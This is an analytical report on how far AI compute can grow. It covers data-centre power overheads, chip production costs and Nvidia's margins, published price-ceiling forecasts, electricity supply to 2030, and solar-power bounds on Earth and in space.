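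Google's share is higher partly because the measurement leaves out the network. Eliminating all the power that doesn't reach the accelerators at a modern AI site would therefore improve efficiency by at most about a quarter to a third of an OOM. No site can achieve this full gain, because accelerators need host processors and networks to work. If the H100 site halved the power of its other equipment and matched Google's best PUE, it would become about 1.5 times as efficient, a gain of 0.17 OOMs. This is slightly more than chips gain in one year if they improve at 40% a year.

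These overheads offer little room for improvement, but they could limit the gains from better chips. If the H100 became 207 times as efficient, the central estimate for CMOS, but the equipment around it still used as much energy per operation, the site's computation per joule would only double. If that equipment also became ten times as efficient, the total gain would be about 19-fold.

So far, the efficiency of the surrounding equipment has kept pace with that of the GPUs. Ardestani and colleagues project that a GB200 limited to 960 watts does 2.4 times the training work of a 700-watt H100, or 1.75 times as much per watt of GPU power. A whole GB200 cluster would do 1.9 times the work of an H100 cluster with the same total power. However, the network's share of power rose from 6% to 8%.

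### What AMD's 20-fold target counts

Chipmakers have begun to set efficiency targets for whole racks. According to AMD's *Advancing Data Center Sustainability*, the company aims for a 20-fold efficiency gain in AI training and inference between 2024 and 2030, or 65% a year. By August 2026, AMD estimated that it had achieved a fourfold gain, ahead of the planned threefold. The estimate combines measurements with modelling for its newest chip, the MI455X.

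The target counts power for processors, memory, switches, storage, and the fans and pumps inside the rack. It excludes cooling outside the rack, so a better PUE would not help AMD reach it. Performance is a weighted index:

| Workload | Sustained FLOP/s | Memory bandwidth | Bandwidth between GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| Inference | 35% | 50% | 15% |

The index also rises when developers switch to numbers with fewer bits. AMD assumes that the share of inference operations using 4-bit arithmetic grew from zero in 2024 to 40% in 2026, while the 16-bit share fell from 66% to 15%. If each halving of precision doubles speed, this change alone makes the average inference operation about 1.7 times as fast. For training, where the shift is smaller, the factor is about 1.2.

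A 20-fold gain on this index would therefore mean a smaller gain in FLOP/J at constant precision, and would use up less than a tenth of the 207-fold headroom. Six years of improvement at 40% a year would provide a factor of 7.5. The remaining factor of 2.7 would have to come from shorter number formats, faster memory and better connections.

AMD also expects two racks in 2030 to do the work of 570 racks in 2024. Most of that reduction comes from putting more computing power into each rack. The electricity needed would fall only 20-fold, so each new rack would draw about 14 times as much power as an old one.

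## How far the price of computation can fall

The owner of an AI chip pays for the hardware and for the electricity that it uses:

cost per operation = hardware price ÷ lifetime operations + electricity price ÷ FLOP/J

A more energy-efficient chip directly reduces the energy cost of computation. It reduces the hardware cost per computation only if it also does more work for the same purchase price. Hardware currently costs about ten times as much as energy, so a fall in hardware prices could make computation much cheaper even if chips never improved again.

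### What the price of an H100 pays for

An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023. SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia's gross margin on it, the share of the price left after production costs, was over 85%. Production therefore cost less than about $4,500. Five years of electricity adds about $3,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Item | Cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Production | At most $4,500 | 14% |
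| Nvidia's gross margin | At least $25,500 | 77% |
| Electricity for five years | $3,000 | 9% |

If the chip were free, the total cost would fall by a factor of 11, from $33,000 to the $3,000 spent on electricity. That $3,000 covers only the power used by the chip itself. In a data centre where 43% of the power reaches the accelerators, the electricity bill would be about $7,000. The owner also has to pay for servers, networks and a building, and cheaper chips don't reduce those costs. If those items cost as much as the chips, free chips would only halve the cost of the site.

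### Chip designers' margins

Nvidia's margins remain high on newer chips. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* compares the chip's production cost with reported prices of $30,000 to $40,000, which implies a margin of about 80%. Nvidia's overall gross margin is lower, at 74.8% according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), because the company sells most of its chips inside servers and racks whose other parts are less profitable.

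At production cost, a B200 would be about five times cheaper. Nvidia would lose money at that price because its gross margin also has to cover research, chip design, software and sales. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports an outlook for the following quarter of $130 billion in revenue, a gross margin of 71–72% and operating expenses of about $11 billion. Production would cost $37 billion and total expenses would be $48 billion, so Nvidia could cut its prices by a factor of 2.7 before making a loss.

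Figures for the wider industry suggest a similar amount of room for prices to fall. Epoch AI estimates that the components of chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon cost $52 billion in 2025. Buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips that year, or 3.8 times as much, according to the quarterly figures behind Epoch AI's price trend. The ratio was about 5.5 in 2024, so components seem to be taking up a growing share of the price, although the two datasets don't cover exactly the same chips.

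The $6,400 production cost of a B200 includes the profits of TSMC, which makes the logic dies, and of the memory manufacturers. More competition among suppliers could therefore bring the chip's price below today's production cost.

### In-house chips

Google and Amazon avoid Nvidia's margin by designing their own chips. According to Epoch AI, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e in the last quarter of 2025 bought 2.5 times as much rated performance as a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300, and a dollar spent on Amazon's Trainium2 bought 1.9 times as much.

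This comparison favors the in-house chips. Google and Amazon did not sell them at the time, so Epoch AI used what the two companies paid their manufacturing partners, whereas Nvidia's prices include its profit margin. The GB300 would match the TPU if Nvidia cut its price by 60%. If the GB300's current margin is similar to the B200's, the reduced price would still be twice what the chip costs to make. The TPU's advantage may therefore come entirely from the exclusion of a seller's margin rather than from a cheaper design.

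Competition has yet to push prices down that far. The TPU v6e and Trainium2 made up only 5% of spending on AI chips in that quarter, while Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 made up 79%. However, Google and its partner Broadcom have recently started selling TPUs to outside customers. If Nvidia had to match TPU prices, the price of computation could fall by a factor of about 2.5, which is close to the largest cut Nvidia could afford.

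### What a chip costs to make

The circuits that do the arithmetic are a small part of the production cost. Epoch AI breaks down the cost of a B200 as follows, with the last row calculated from the total.

| Component | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory, 192 GB | $2,900 | 45% |
| Advanced packaging, which joins the dies and memory | $1,100 | 17% |
| Losses from failed packages | $1,000 | 16% |
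| Two logic dies | $900 | 14% |
| Power delivery, circuit board, assembly and testing | $500 | 8% |

Fewer defects would lower the cost somewhat. When packaging fails, the manufacturer loses the logic dies and the memory too. Epoch AI assumes that 65% to 95% of packages and 40% to 70% of logic dies work. Perfect yields at both stages would reduce the cost of making a B200 by a factor of 1.3, to about $5,000.

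Smaller transistors no longer lower the price much either. Even if the logic dies cost nothing, a B200 would be only 14% cheaper to make. To lower production costs substantially, the industry needs cheaper memory, but memory has been getting more expensive.

### Scarce memory

*Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (2026), an analysis by Venkat Somala of Epoch AI, finds that four chip designers increased their spending on high-bandwidth memory from about $12 billion in 2024 to $32 billion in 2025. Memory's share of component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. Somala expected the share to rise again in 2026 because supply was tight and prices were rising. Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its planned $190 billion in capital spending to higher component prices, and Meta raised its spending forecast by $10 billion for the same reason.

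The increase in memory cost may be much larger for the newest systems. Boquillón's *Nvidia Vera Rubin Bill of Materials and the Investment Opportunities* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that memory costs about $2 million in a Vera Rubin rack, compared with $375,000 in a GB300 rack. That is about $28,000 for each of the Vera Rubin rack's 72 chips, over four times the production cost of a whole B200. An investment newsletter quoting a bank's report is weak evidence for so large an increase, though a rise is consistent with what Microsoft and Meta have said.

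Higher memory prices may also explain part of the expected fall in Nvidia's gross margin, from about 75% to 71–72%. A margin that shrinks because costs are rising doesn't make chips cheaper for buyers. Nvidia has raised its commitments to suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer, so it does not seem to expect supply to become plentiful soon.

The economic model *GATE* includes this effect as an adjustment cost that grows faster than the rate of investment. New chip factories take 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production, and it is hard to speed up production of the specialised equipment inside them. To calculate the adjustment cost, the model raises the rate of expansion to a power greater than two. With a power of exactly two and an adjustment time of one year, each chip costs 1.5 times the normal price when hardware is added at a rate that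 would double the stock in a year, and twice the normal price at a rate that would triple it. Rapid growth in demand can keep prices high for years, but it does not change how cheap chips could be once demand levels off.

### Design costs and a longer service life

If chip designs stopped changing with each generation, companies could spread the cost of one design over many more chips. The direct saving would be modest, because Nvidia's operating expenses are only about 8.5% of its expected revenue. Eliminating all of them would lower today's prices by a factor of 1.09, or by a factor of 1.3 if Nvidia were already selling at break-even. TSMC, the memory makers and their equipment suppliers also have development costs, which are part of the production cost.

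The indirect effects could be larger. Splitting Infinity's *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* argues that nearly any country can obtain chip technology about ten years old, because the know-how has spread and the equipment is for sale. If the best chips stopped improving, other manufacturers would catch up within about a decade and competition would bring prices down. The essay puts this perhaps 30 years away. China's strength in older chips supports the argument, but the argument assumes that the leading companies have no other way to protect their position.

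A halt in progress would also make it worthwhile to keep chips for longer. If new chips instead offered 49% more performance per dollar and 40% more per watt each year, then after six years enough new hardware to replace an H100 would cost about $2,700. That is $550 a year over five years, plus $80 a year for electricity. The old chip uses about $610 of electricity a year, so replacing it would cost roughly the same as continuing to run it. Data-centre overheads would make replacement worthwhile even sooner.

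If new chips were no better than old ones, owners would have no reason to replace a chip that still worked. Splitting Infinity suggests they could use the same hardware for decades. Keeping an H100 for ten years instead of five would lower the total cost of its computation by a factor of 1.8, and keeping it for twenty would lower it by a factor of 3.1. But chips wear out, and it is uncertain how many would survive twenty years of constant use.

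### Slower clocks and cheaper electricity

At present prices, slowing chips down to save energy is not worth the cost of the extra chips. For an idealised circuit whose energy per operation is proportional to its speed, the total cost is

hardware cost ÷ relative speed + electricity cost × relative speed

The total is lowest at the speed where the two terms are equal. By this formula, an H100's owner would get cheaper computation from a faster clock, if the chip could tolerate the heat. Even at a production cost of $4,500, the hardware would cost more than five years of electricity, so slower clocks won't make computation much cheaper until hardware costs far less.

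Cheaper electricity has little effect today for the same reason. Lowering its price from 10 cents to 1 cent per kilowatt-hour would cut the five-year cost of an H100 from $33,000 to $30,300. If hardware were nearly free, the same reduction would make computation almost ten times cheaper. It would also remove most of the remaining incentive to slow chips down, so estimates should not include the full gain from both cheaper electricity and slower chips.

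The next table applies the main changes to an H100 without making the chip any faster or more efficient. Halving the production cost is an illustrative assumption.

| Change | Cost of five years of computation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | $33,000 | 1 |
| Nvidia sells at production cost | $7,500 | 4.4 |
| Production cost halves, with the same percentage margin | $18,000 | 1.8 |
| The chip lasts ten years | $18,000 | 1.8 |
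| Electricity costs 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | $30,300 | 1.09 |
| All four | $1,400 | 23 |

All four together give 1.4 OOMs. Several of them depend on chips no longer improving, so most of this gain would probably come after the gains from better technology.

### The price ceiling in GATE

*GATE* sets a much higher limit by assuming that electricity is eventually the only cost that matters. Its ceiling starts from the CMOS limit of about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J for 4-bit numbers and an electricity price of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, at which a dollar buys 3.6 × 10⁸ joules:

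5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J × 3.6 × 10⁸ J/$ = 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar

*GATE* rounds this to 10²⁴ and spreads it over ten years of use, which gives a ceiling of 10²³ FLOP per year per dollar. The starting value is 10¹⁸, based on an H100 that performs 3 × 10²² FLOP a year and costs about $30,000. The ceiling is therefore five orders of magnitude higher, and the table shows where they come from.

| Source | Factor | OOMs |
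|---|---|---|
| More efficient chips at constant precision | 207 | 2.3 |
| 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones | 16 | 1.2 |
| Hardware becomes nearly free | 10 | 1.0 |
| Electricity at 1 cent instead of 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Cost spread over ten years instead of five | ÷ 2 | −0.3 |
| Total | 166,000 | 5.2 |

Rounding accounts for the difference between 5.2 and the stated five. Without the change in precision, the ceiling would be about four orders of magnitude above the starting point.

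A longer service life lowers the ceiling because a dollar's worth of electricity pays for a fixed number of operations. If the chip performs them over ten years instead of five, it performs half as many each year. *GATE* is inconsistent about service life, because elsewhere it assumes that computing hardware loses 30% of its capacity a year. At that rate, a dollar of hardware delivers a total of only 3.3 years' worth of its initial output, so even at the ceiling it would provide about a third of the 10²⁴ operations in the derivation.

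A more serious problem is the assumption that hardware becomes nearly free. This is a bigger change than the factor of ten suggests, because it comes on top of a large fall in the cost of electricity per operation. At the efficiency limit, a chip performing 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per second would draw 0.2 watts and use about 18 cents of electricity in ten years. To reach even half of the unrounded ceiling, the hardware could cost no more than that electricity.

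Today's hardware costs far more than 18 cents. A B200 performs about 10¹⁶ 4-bit operations per second when it isn't skipping zeros, so it costs $640 to produce for every 10¹⁵ operations per second. The logic dies alone account for $90 of that, which is 500 times the 18 cents.

Better designs and smaller transistors could close some of this gap. An H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation per clock cycle. If a 4-bit operation needs a quarter as many, that is 37,000, while the midpoint of the CMOS model implies about 3,000. Reaching that midpoint would save a factor of 12, and imec's forecast of 3.2 times the density by 2038 would bring the total saving to a factor of about 40, provided that each square millimetre of silicon cost the same as now. The logic would still be about 13 times too expensive. The low voltages needed to approach the efficiency limit would widen the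 gap, because they slow chips down, so the same work requires more silicon.

Manufacturing costs allow a rough alternative to the GATE ceiling. Sold at production cost, a B200 would provide about 5 × 10¹⁹ 4-bit operations per year per dollar. If the whole chip's cost per operation fell 40-fold, this would rise to 2 × 10²¹, or 3.3 orders of magnitude above *GATE*'s starting value. Cheaper wafers could raise this figure, and expensive memory could lower it.

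*GATE* allows for such a result. It puts the ceiling between 10²¹ and 10²⁵, two OOMs either side of its central estimate, and warns that other bottlenecks might stop progress before efficiency and electricity prices both reach their limits. Manufacturing cost is probably one of those bottlenecks, so the lower half of the range is more plausible than the upper half.

### Cotra's forecast of six OOMs

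Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made an influential earlier forecast in a 2020 report on when developers could afford to train AI that transforms the economy. *Transformative AI and Compute* summarises her forecast as the price of computation halving every 2.5 years and levelling off by 2100, after falling by about six orders of magnitude, half as many as computing gained between the 1960s and the 2020s.

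Cotra explained how the price could fall about 144-fold in the first 20 years or so:

| Source | Factor |
|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 |
| Chips designed for deep learning | 6 |
| Spreading research and development costs over more units | 2 |
| Spreading the purchase price over a longer life | 2 |
| Economies of scale, specialisation and further optimisation | 2 |

The factor of six combines a threefold saving from moving less data with a twofold saving from using 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. The last three rows cover cheaper rather than better hardware and together give a factor of eight. Recent figures suggest that this total is reasonable but that Cotra divided it up wrongly. Nvidia's operating expenses are too small for its design costs to yield a twofold saving, while its margin, which isn't listed separately, could yield more than that.

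A 144-fold improvement is 2.2 orders of magnitude. The other 3.8 would have to come after about 2040, and Cotra gave much less detail about those. Hadshar compiled Cotra's arguments in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Cotra thought it wrong to extrapolate the slow progress of 2008 to 2018 over a much longer period, because the earlier, faster trend had continued through several changes of technology. She also expected unforeseen improvements to silicon chips and thought another technology, such as optical computing, might replace them. Three-dimensional circuits, reversible computing and quantum computing seemed more distant to her.

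Six orders of magnitude is therefore a judgement about long-run progress rather than a limit derived from physics. Cotra's model levels off at 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar, the same number that *GATE* reaches before dividing by ten years, but the agreement means little because the methods are so different. Hadshar quotes Cotra as saying that the hardware price forecasts were the "most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all the estimates in her report, and that she trusted them only until about 2040.

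Cotra corrected the starting point two years later. The 2020 report had used the V100, but the A100 offered two to three times as much performance per dollar. Large companies also paid only a third to a half of the rental price she had assumed, and utilisation had risen from about a third to perhaps a half. Together, these corrections amount to a factor of 6 to 14, and Cotra raised her estimate for 2025 from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. If the ceiling is unchanged, the remaining room for improvement shrinks from 6.4 to 5.4 OOMs.

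Superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) expected slower progress. Their median forecasts in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute implied that the price would halve every 4.1 years until 2050. Hadshar attributes part of the difference to the question, which did not cover savings specific to machine learning. Some participants had also used an outdated list of processors, so they predicted future prices higher than those already available. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of FLOP per dollar had exceeded both the superforecasters' forecast for 2024 and Cotra's revised forecast for 2025.

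### Performance per dollar since 2023

Performance per dollar has since improved faster than either forecast. In August 2026, Epoch AI reported that it had grown by 49% a year for AI chips since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At 49%, it doubles every 1.7 years. The estimate covers 24 types of chip and weights each by how much buyers spent on it, after adjusting for inflation.

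Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, while buyers were mostly choosing the H100, then roughly doubled each year as they switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nearly all the improvement came from new chips that cost more but performed much more computation. Price cuts on existing chips contributed little, since the H100's price fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025.

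The data cover only 12 quarters and one major change of generation, so the growth rate depends on how one measures it. Performance per dollar was 2.5 times as high at the end of 2025 as at the start of 2023, or growth of 40% a year rather than 49%. A longer comparison supports the higher rate. According to Epoch AI, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 and is roughly 200 times as fast, so it offers about 37 times the performance per dollar, which is also growth of 49% a year over nine years.

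Epoch AI's earlier estimates were lower than the 2026 one. One found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.07 years, or grew 40% a year, for GPUs commonly used in machine learning, and *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gave a still lower rate. Those studies tracked the chips on the market, whereas the 2026 estimate tracks what people bought, so its higher rate does not necessarily mean that progress has sped up.

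The 2026 estimate multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. A chip that does four times as many operations with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones therefore scores the same with either. Measured this way, GATE's ceiling is about 41,000 times the H100's performance per dollar at its 2023 price, and the rough limit based on manufacturing costs is about 500 times. If performance per dollar grew 49% a year, chips would reach the manufacturing-cost limit in about 2039 and GATE's ceiling in about 2050.

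## Total AI computation that the energy supply allows

The total computation that AI can perform depends on its power supply as well as on the efficiency of its chips:

total FLOP/s = power available to AI × chip FLOP/J ÷ overhead

Overhead here means the number of watts a site draws for each watt that reaches its accelerators. It is about 2.3 for H100 servers in a building with a PUE of 1.14.

### The calculation for 2030

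Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports that the IEA expects data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2030, double the present amount. The figure comes from the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Spread over the 8,760 hours of a year, 1,000 TWh is an average of 114 gigawatts (GW). If all of it went into H100s, they could perform

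1.14 × 10¹¹ W × 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/J ≈ 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP/s

with 16-bit numbers. Chips at the central CMOS ceiling, 207 times as efficient, could perform 3.3 × 10²⁵.

Both results are too high because AI gets only part of the electricity. In April 2026 the IEA projected that electricity use by all data centres would rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, and that use at AI-focused sites would triple. AI-focused sites would then use at most about 700 TWh in 2030, assuming that use at other data centres didn't fall. If use at other data centres grew by 8% to 11% a year, the range that Epoch AI found in forecasts in 2024, AI-focused sites would use 300 to 465 TWh, or a third to a half of the total.

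Half of 1,000 TWh a year averages 57 GW, of which about 25 GW reaches the accelerators after overheads. That supports 3.4 × 10²² FLOP/s at the H100's efficiency and 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s at the CMOS ceiling, both less than a quarter of the figures above. The second estimate holds only if cooling, networks and host processors also improve as much as the chips do.

The first number is too low as a forecast because the H100 will be eight years old in 2030. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counts more than 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide (each is the 8-bit speed of one H100), with the chips alone drawing over 10 GW. That is about 700 watts per H100-equivalent, so the average AI chip in 2025 was about as efficient as an H100, which was then three years old. The average chip in 2030 will be 5.4 times as efficient as an H100 if it is also three years behind the newest chips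 and efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year. AI's half of the electricity would then support about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP/s.

### How fast the total is growing

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown but cannot distinguish them from chance. They may also reflect a pause between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

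Growth of 2.5-fold a year is 0.40 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. Energy efficiency, improving at the usual 40% a year, supplies about 0.15 of that. The remaining 0.25 comes from selling more chips, which together need about 1.8 times as much power each year. OpenAI's growth relied even more on added power. According to Epoch AI, the company tripled its data-centre power in 2024 and again in 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold a year, so better hardware contributed a factor of only about 1.3 a year.

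The world's total stock of AI computation has grown at a similar rate. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025, and a later estimate puts its growth at 2.6-fold in a year.

Electricity use has grown more slowly than either. Consumption at AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025, while the capacity of cutting-edge data centres built for AI, which the IEA calls "AI factories", more than tripled in 18 months. The difference is partly because operators fill new sites with servers gradually and chips rarely draw their full rated power.

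The IEA projects that AI's electricity use will triple in five years, which is growth of 25% a year, half the rate of 2025. If efficiency also improved by 40% a year, total AI computation would grow about 1.75-fold a year, or 16-fold from 2025 to 2030. At the current rate of 2.6-fold a year, it would grow almost 120-fold. Either AI computation will soon grow much more slowly than it does now, or AI will use far more electricity than the IEA expects.

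Other forecasters have extended the trend. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW at full load, including overheads, which is close to New York State's peak demand. If that grew 1.8-fold a year, it would reach about 570 GW at the end of 2030. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025) cites a forecast of up to 327 GW from the research organisation RAND. For the United States alone, the American Public Power Association reports a forecast of more than 50 GW by 2030, up from about 5 GW. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) projects 100 GW for US AI data centres if the trend continues.

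| Forecast for 2030 | What it covers | Power |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2026 | Average use of all data centres in the world | 114 GW |
| American Public Power Association | Capacity for AI in the US | Over 50 GW |
| Ostrovsky | Capacity for AI in the US, on trend | 100 GW |
| RAND, in the ITU report | Capacity for AI in the world, high case | 327 GW |

The gap narrows when RAND's capacity figure is converted to average power draw. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis estimated that data centres draw, on average, 40% to 60% of the power their connections allow. At 50%, RAND's 327 GW would mean an average draw of 164 GW, which is still about three times the half of the IEA figure attributed to AI.

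### What could hold back supply before 2030

The world as a whole is not short of electricity. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports an IEA forecast that total consumption will rise from 28,200 TWh in 2025 to 33,600 TWh in 2030, with data centres taking about a tenth of the increase. Renewable output should grow by about 1,000 TWh every year, over 600 TWh of it from solar panels, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*. One year of that growth would cover the entire increase in data centres' demand from 2025 to 2030.

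The difficulty is getting power to a particular site by a particular date. Grid connections are slow, so some developers plan to generate their own electricity from gas. Gas turbines are also in short supply, and total orders rose by 70% in 2025. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of onsite gas power for data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. These plants have no grid to fall back on, so their owners have to build 30% to 70% more capacity than the load requires. Developers had started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the US projects that the IEA tracks by satellite.

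*AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) puts the planned capacity of 93 large AI factories at around 50 GW and identifies power grids, rather than chips, as the real bottleneck. Data centres take less time to build than most of the power infrastructure that serves them. Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years, whereas recent US power stations of more than 3 GW took around five.

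Ostrovsky expects supply to follow demand anyway, because electricity is cheap compared with chips, and operators who can afford the chips can also pay extra for power. xAI, for example, used gas turbines to get a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days. The grid also has spare capacity outside peak hours. If data centres partly shut down when demand is highest, cutting their annual consumption by 0.25%, the US grid could serve another 76 GW. But Ostrovsky admits that operators would already do this if it were easy. Operators also can't buy turbines that manufacturers have already sold to someone else, however much they are willing to pay, so the argument is stronger for 2030 than for 2027.

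Chip production is the other limit. In 2024 Epoch AI judged that power would run short first, followed by advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. It estimated that manufacturers could supply 100 million H100-equivalents for a single training run by 2030, with a range of 20 to 400 million. A developer could use perhaps 10% to 40% of the world's supply for one run, so the central estimate implies 250 million to a billion worldwide. If the total grew 2.6-fold a year from 15 million, it would reach 250 million at the end of 2028 and a billion in the spring of 2030.

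Even at five times the H100's efficiency, a billion H100-equivalents would need about 320 GW including overheads, nearly all the power in RAND's high forecast. Unless the power supply grows as fast as in that forecast, power will be the tighter limit by the end of the decade, as the 2024 analysis predicted. Before then, memory may be the tighter limit, since the IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last at least until the end of 2027.

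### One per cent of the world's power

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), by Shiller of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, caps total AI computation at about 10²³ FLOP/s if AI uses 1% of the world's power. The report estimates how many AI systems might have traits such as stable goals, personality and general intelligence, which would make them candidates for moral consideration. It uses the cap in one of its two approaches, which starts from the supply of AI chips.

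The number is about right for current hardware. One per cent of the electricity that the world used in 2025 averages 32 GW. With that much power, H100s could deliver 4.6 × 10²² FLOP/s at 16 bits or 9 × 10²² at 8 bits. Overheads would more than halve both figures.

10²³ FLOP/s is too low a limit for the coming decades, though. If chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, the same electricity will support ten times as much computation after seven years. At the CMOS efficiency ceiling, 32 GW would support about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s after overheads. The world's AI chips could perform 3 × 10²² 8-bit operations per second at the end of 2025, and if their total rated speed grows 2.6-fold a year, it will pass 10²³ in the spring of 2027.

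The number of minds this could support depends on how much computation each one needs. Forethought estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP. Spread over 30 years, that is about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, roughly what one H100 provides. At that rate, 10²³ FLOP/s would run 100 million minds continuously. Shiller expects hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and possibly billions by 2050, yet considers computation unlikely to be a hard limit. There can be more minds than the hardware could run continuously, because a virtual friend or assistant is idle most of the day, and one model on one cluster might hold conversations as a hundred different friends.

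### Forethought's upper bounds

Forethought asks how far AI's energy supply could grow if nothing but physics stood in the way. Its answer has three steps:

- AI's share of the world's electricity rises 100-fold, from 0.1–0.3% to 10–30%.
- Solar power on Earth raises the economy's energy capture about 3,000-fold.
- Solar power in space raises it a further billionfold, by capturing the Sun's whole output.

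The first two steps multiply to a factor of 300,000, or 5.5 orders of magnitude, which Forethought rounds to 5. The third step adds nine orders of magnitude. Forethought labels this the room for growth in chip production, but the calculation includes only how many chips the energy could run and doesn't consider whether factories could make them.

Forethought's starting figure for AI's share of the world's electricity is out of date. It multiplied data centres' share, 1% to 1.5%, by the 10% to 20% of data centres that ran AI, which gives 0.1% to 0.3%. Data centres used 1.7% of the world's electricity in 2025, up from 1.5% in 2024 (IEA, *Energy demand from AI*). On the growth assumptions used above, AI-focused sites used 100 to 155 TWh of that, or 0.4% to 0.55% of all electricity. If their use grows by another 25% to 50%, their share will be 0.4% to 0.8% in 2026. From 0.5%, the share would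 have to grow 20 to 60 times to reach 10% to 30%, so AI has already used up 0.2 to 0.7 OOMs of the first step.

The 3,000-fold step is much more doubtful. The world now generates 3.2 terawatts (TW) of electricity on average, so 3,000 times as much would be about 9,700 TW. Sunlight at ground level averages roughly 180 watts per square metre over day, night and all weather. Panels that convert 20% of it produce 36 watts per square metre, so generating 9,700 TW would take 270 million square kilometres of panels, while the Earth has only 149 million square kilometres of land. Panels twice as efficient would still cover nine tenths of that land.

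Heat is also a problem, because nearly all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat. Spread over the Earth's surface, 9,700 TW is 19 watts per square metre, while doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide traps a little under 4. With nuclear or fusion power, all of that heat would be added to what the Earth already absorbs from the sun. Solar panels would add less, since the ground would have absorbed much of the sunlight anyway, but they are darker than most land. A panel that absorbs an extra 20% of the sunlight compared with bare ground, and turns 20% of the sunlight into electricity, warms the planet by as much energy as it generates. Floating panels would largely avoid this because the ocean is already dark.

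A less extreme case is to cover a tenth of the land, an area nearly as large as Russia, with solar panels. They would generate about 540 TW, or 170 times today's electricity output, and add about 1 watt of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, which is already a large change to the climate.

Most of the materials for such an expansion are plentiful, since panels consist largely of glass, aluminium and silicon, but silver is scarce. Manufacturers now use around 10 milligrams of silver per watt of panel capacity. At that rate the panels would need 30 million tonnes, some 50 times the known reserves, so copper would have to replace silver. If solar output kept growing at its current rate of a little over 600 TWh a year, or 0.07 TW of average power, it would take nearly 8,000 years to reach 540 TW. It would take about 33 years if annual additions doubled every three years.

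With a 170-fold increase instead of a 3,000-fold one, and the updated starting share, AI's power could grow by 3.5 to 4.0 orders of magnitude on Earth. This is 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude less than Forethought's unrounded figure.

Capturing energy in space avoids the limits on land and heat. A billion times 9,700 TW is about 2.5% of the Sun's output, so the last step is a conservative estimate if the starting point is electricity. Supplying that much power at the Earth's distance from the Sun would take collectors with about half the mass of the Moon, assuming they convert 20% of the light and weigh one kilogram per square metre. Collectors nearer the Sun could be smaller.

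The next table converts these amounts of power into 16-bit FLOP/s after overheads. All rows except the first are based on AI using 30% of the electricity, the top of Forethought's range.

| Source of power | Power for AI | At H100 efficiency | At the CMOS ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of data-centre use in 2030 | 57 GW | 3.4 × 10²² | 7 × 10²⁴ |
| Today's electricity supply | 1 TW | 6 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
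| Panels on a tenth of the land | 160 TW | 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Forethought's bound for Earth | 2,900 TW | 1.7 × 10²⁷ | 3.6 × 10²⁹ |
| Forethought's bound for the Sun | 2.9 × 10¹² TW | 1.7 × 10³⁶ | 3.6 × 10³⁸ |

On Earth, more power and better chips offer comparable room for growth. More power adds about 3.5 OOMs (from the first row to the third), and better chips add 2.3 (from an H100 to the CMOS ceiling).

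### Data centres in orbit

Several companies want to use solar power in space much sooner, by putting AI chips on satellites. This would increase the power available without changing FLOP/J. In an orbit that stays in sunlight, a panel receives about 1,360 watts per square metre almost all the time, so it generates seven or eight times as much electricity as the same panel on the ground. The operator also needs no land, grid connection or overnight batteries.

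A satellite has to radiate its heat, because space has no air or water to carry it away. A surface at 27°C radiates about 460 watts per square metre from each side. A 1 GW site in orbit would therefore need at least 1.1 square kilometres of two-sided radiators and 3.7 square kilometres of 20% efficient solar panels.

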